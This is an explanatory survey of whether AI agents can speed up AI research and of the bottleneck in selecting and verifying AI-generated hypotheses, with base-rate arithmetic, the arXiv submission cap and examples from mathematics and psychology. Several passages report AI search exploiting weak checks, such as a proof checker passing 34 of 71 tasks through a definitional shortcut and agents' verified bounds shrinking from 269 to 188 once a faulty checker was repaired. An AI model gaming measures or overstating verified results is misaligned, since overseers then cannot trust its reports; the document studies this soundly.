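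A twofold acceleration is weak evidence about the ceiling. With equal weights on labour and computing, and computing fixed, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour if ρ is 0 and 4.5 times as much if ρ is −0.2. Nobody can measure AI labour accurately enough to distinguish the two cases. The acceleration also doesn't show how much overlooked techniques contributed, since agents that only wrote code faster would speed up research too.

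In a July note, METR (2026) summarised a paper in which two of its researchers and seven other economists considered whether a shortage of data, computing or experiments would stop an acceleration. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

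### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Recent results in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. He thinks AI's persistence and ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields are even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company will accept any change that makes training cheaper, even if nobody can explain it.

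Patel's example of an overlooked technique is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented it in 2015 instead of 2017, because many of them already knew the value of attention, its central mechanism. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 36-fold during a two-year delay.

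Patel also reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This figure shows how much the company relies on AI, but not how many good ideas the AI has produced.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that researchers already have such a measure for the main stage of training, namely how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) to a proposal to set limits on AI development using perplexity, which is the same measure in another form. He argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If he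 is right, agents that search for lower prediction error could find many improvements that hardly matter to users.

Wu also pointed out that AI needs good data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explains more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs do. Most of the gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Patel argues that AI researchers do this work without expertise in other subjects, so agents could do it too. The finding also suggests that some overlooked techniques may concern the choice of training text. Karpathy's agent would have missed these because it could edit only the training code.

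Current models still have weaknesses as researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the most important findings. Reusing ideas is not a serious handicap in a search for overlooked techniques, since many such techniques are existing ideas applied in new places. The other two weaknesses are more serious, because a search depends on trying again and recognising good results. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer also sees research taste as the bottleneck, and thinks it will be hard to train because no model can practise by repeating the history of a field.

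Forecasts still differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

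Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. But researchers need computing to find better methods, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

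## Choosing what to test and checking what was found, 2026

AI systems can now propose hypotheses, write the code to test them and, in some fields, run the experiments. Someone still has to decide which candidates deserve an expensive test and which apparent successes are real. If that work stays slow, cheap trials will mostly add to a backlog of unchecked claims, and the useful techniques among them will do little good until someone checks them.

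### Plentiful ideas and scarce checks

Tao told Patel that AI has cut the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, much as the internet did for the cost of communication. People can now produce thousands of theories for a single problem. But scientists typically take a few years to agree on the merits of one paper, and nobody knows how to assess a thousand papers a day.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. When one stage speeds up, work piles up at the next. Machine-checked proofs speed up verification, but Tao expects the last stage to stay the slowest. He also considers it the most valuable, because many applications become feasible only once people have fully digested the theory behind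 them.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, extends the argument to laboratory science. It argues that agents make conjectures easy to produce, but refuting one still takes equipment, institutions and time. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that if machines did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, the remaining limits on science would be choosing questions, getting access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

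DeBardeleben accepts that capable agents would also make choosing what to test and checking the results easier, since both involve reasoning, but argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made.

AI may already be good at choosing what to test in some cases. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. But with only five drugs, this could be luck. If two of the five work and both choosers are equally good, Co-Scientist would have picked both working drugs three times in ten by chance.

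Choosing the right hypotheses to test matters most just before the expensive tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect a finding.

### A million candidates

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, one in 1,000 of them good, and a cheap test passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. The test would pass 950 good candidates and 49,950 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of those that pass would be good, as in the earlier example of 100,000 candidates.

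A second test with the same error rates helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| Tests passed | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Two | 903 | 2,498 | 27% |
| Three | 857 | 125 | 87% |

A second test also saves money. If a decisive check costs $1,000, checking everything that passed one test costs $50.9 million, or about $54,000 for each good candidate. Adding a second test at $10 a candidate reduces the total for that test and the decisive checks to about $3.9 million, or $4,300 for each good candidate, but it loses another 5% of the good ones.

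Most of this benefit disappears if the two tests make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the 49,950 bad candidates that passed the first test did so because of a flaw that the second test shares. The second test then passes all 24,975 of those and 5% of the rest, and only about 3% of the survivors are good. For example, running the A-Lab's X-ray software twice would not have revealed its failure to distinguish ordered from disordered crystals.

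A test can also get worse when a search targets it, because the search finds candidates that exploit the test's weaknesses. Tao expects AI to do this often, since it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what people want to measure. In one research swarm (a large group of cooperating agents), a proof checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

### The growing backlog

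*AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the survey found that the backlog of untested hypotheses is growing, and that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey doesn't show how good the untested hypotheses are, and the backlog may be growing partly because AI has made it easy to write down weak ones.

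Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, created a backlog of their own. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a research area, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments, almost 1,700 pages in all. If each of these 53 items took three working days to review, one person would need more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the material they had checked, but they had not checked all of it.

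They also describe a larger search by Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, who mined 51,000 papers for open problems and found about 6,500 candidates. Automated grading selected 77 results. Experts reviewed only fifteen, which is about a fifth of the selected results and about 0.2% of the problems. One result later turned out to be already known.

Researchers would have a lot of sorting to do even with a reliable test of correctness. Another group's AI screen of 700 Erdős problems flagged 212 candidate solutions. The group graded 200 of them and found that 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries.

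The clearest sign of strain is at arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the site but do not referee it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. It had already toughened its rules on quality, and CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension.

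Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The cap does give authors, who know their work better than a moderator does, a reason to choose their best results. But it applies regardless of quality, so someone whose agents found ten useful techniques would need five months to post them as separate papers. A limit per person would also do little about growth that came from more people each submitting one or two papers.

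### A better theory that predicted worse

Discarding every idea that does badly in a quick test would shorten the queue but could lose the best ones. Tao's example is Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the Sun. When Copernicus published it in 1543, its predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre. Astronomers had adjusted Ptolemy's theory for more than a thousand years. Copernicus's was simpler, but it wrongly assumed that orbits were built from circles.

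The Sun-centred theory became the more accurate one only when Johannes Kepler replaced its circular orbits with ellipses in the early 1600s. He relied on Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before them. A program that ranked theories by their errors in 1550 would have rejected Copernicus's theory. A more reliable test would have rejected it too, because its predictions were worse at the time. The program needed to estimate how accurate the unfinished theory could become, but it measured only current errors.

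Quick tests can also favour a false theory. Bode's law is a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, based on the six planets known at the time. Astronomers then discovered Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, and both fitted the pattern. But Neptune was far from the distance the law predicted, and Tao calls the earlier agreement a fluke.

Tao thinks nobody can fully judge an idea when it first appears, because its value depends partly on what others later do with it. A research programme could spend some of its budget on ideas that predict poorly but have another merit, such as simplicity. But that brings back the base-rate problem, because most simple theories that predict poorly are wrong.

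### Overlooking the same alternatives

Another problem is that some ideas are never proposed for testing. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* that scientists who consider only theories from the same AI agents may overlook good alternatives that those agents are unlikely to propose.

Running more trials is a poor way to find an idea that a model is very unlikely to propose. If the model has one chance in ten million of proposing the idea on each try, a million proposals have only about a 10% chance of including it. Someone with a different background might have one chance in a thousand on each try, which gives a 63% chance of reaching the idea within a thousand proposals.

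DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues that shows a search narrowing in this way. Their system built a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts, but these no longer took it further from its starting point. It kept finding new connections between distant concepts, which suits a search for overlooked connections in published work but not a search for ideas outside it.

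Changing the instructions only partly solves this. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) suggest combining language models with methods that derive equations directly from data. Language models inherit biases from their training text, while the equation-based methods can express fewer kinds of theory.

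Shared assumptions also make a research programme riskier than it appears from its individual projects. If a laboratory runs 100 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 38,000. Now suppose that the projects all rely on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all of them fail is 50%. DeBardeleben therefore recommends reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest.

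AI reviewers can share blind spots too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a million judges would be worth only 2.3.

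People also tend to overlook the same things, as physicists did when they followed a rule of thumb and passed over magnesium diboride. AI could make this worse if a few companies' models supplied most of the hypotheses in every field. Using models from several developers should help, but it would help less if the developers trained them on much the same text.

### Where automated checking has worked

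Computers can take over much of the checking, especially when a program can test a result exactly. One example is the search for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a set number of steps. A public table lists the records for 126 combinations of these limits. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to October 7, across 80 of the combinations. The table doesn't show how many of these came from AI, but they coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search.

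Judging written arguments is harder, but AI can do it quite well when it has a reference solution to compare them with. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), an AI judge graded proofs this way, and human auditors then graded 50 of them without seeing its scores. The auditors passed all 36 proofs that the judge had passed and two of the 14 it had failed. With a sample this small, up to about 8% of the proofs the judge passes could still be wrong. Open problems also have no reference solution.

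Prystawski and colleagues automated experiments on people. Their agents write psychological theories as programs, choose the questions that best distinguish between them, recruit participants online, and revise the theories to fit the answers. One set of experiments asked participants which of several objects a speaker meant. Three runs each produced a winning theory. To check whether the apparent improvements held up, the group tested all three theories on new data from 1,108 participants, using an analysis it had registered in advance. Two clearly beat the best theory the agents had started with, but the third did not. The approach works because online experiments are fast and cheap, unlike most laboratory work.

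Agents can also make checks that people usually skip, such as rerunning somebody else's calculations, which can take days. An agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. In the Purdue experiment, agents first reported verified bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Agents later audited the results and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After they repaired the program, only 188 of the bounds passed.

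The fair comparison is with human reviewers, who also miss a lot. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. AI can save reviewers time by sorting results first. The system in *Bolzano* (2026) extracts open problems from papers and spends a fixed budget on each, so that people can concentrate on the most promising output. Tao thinks journals could use AI filters in a similar way but would still need human referees.

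Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the results that agents have accepted and publish the error rate. The sample does not need to grow with the number of results. If experts check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest are wrong, whether agents have accepted ten thousand results or a million.

Finding good candidates that the agents rejected is much harder. In the example of a million candidates, the first test rejects 949,100, of which only 50 are good. A random sample of 300 rejects would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them.
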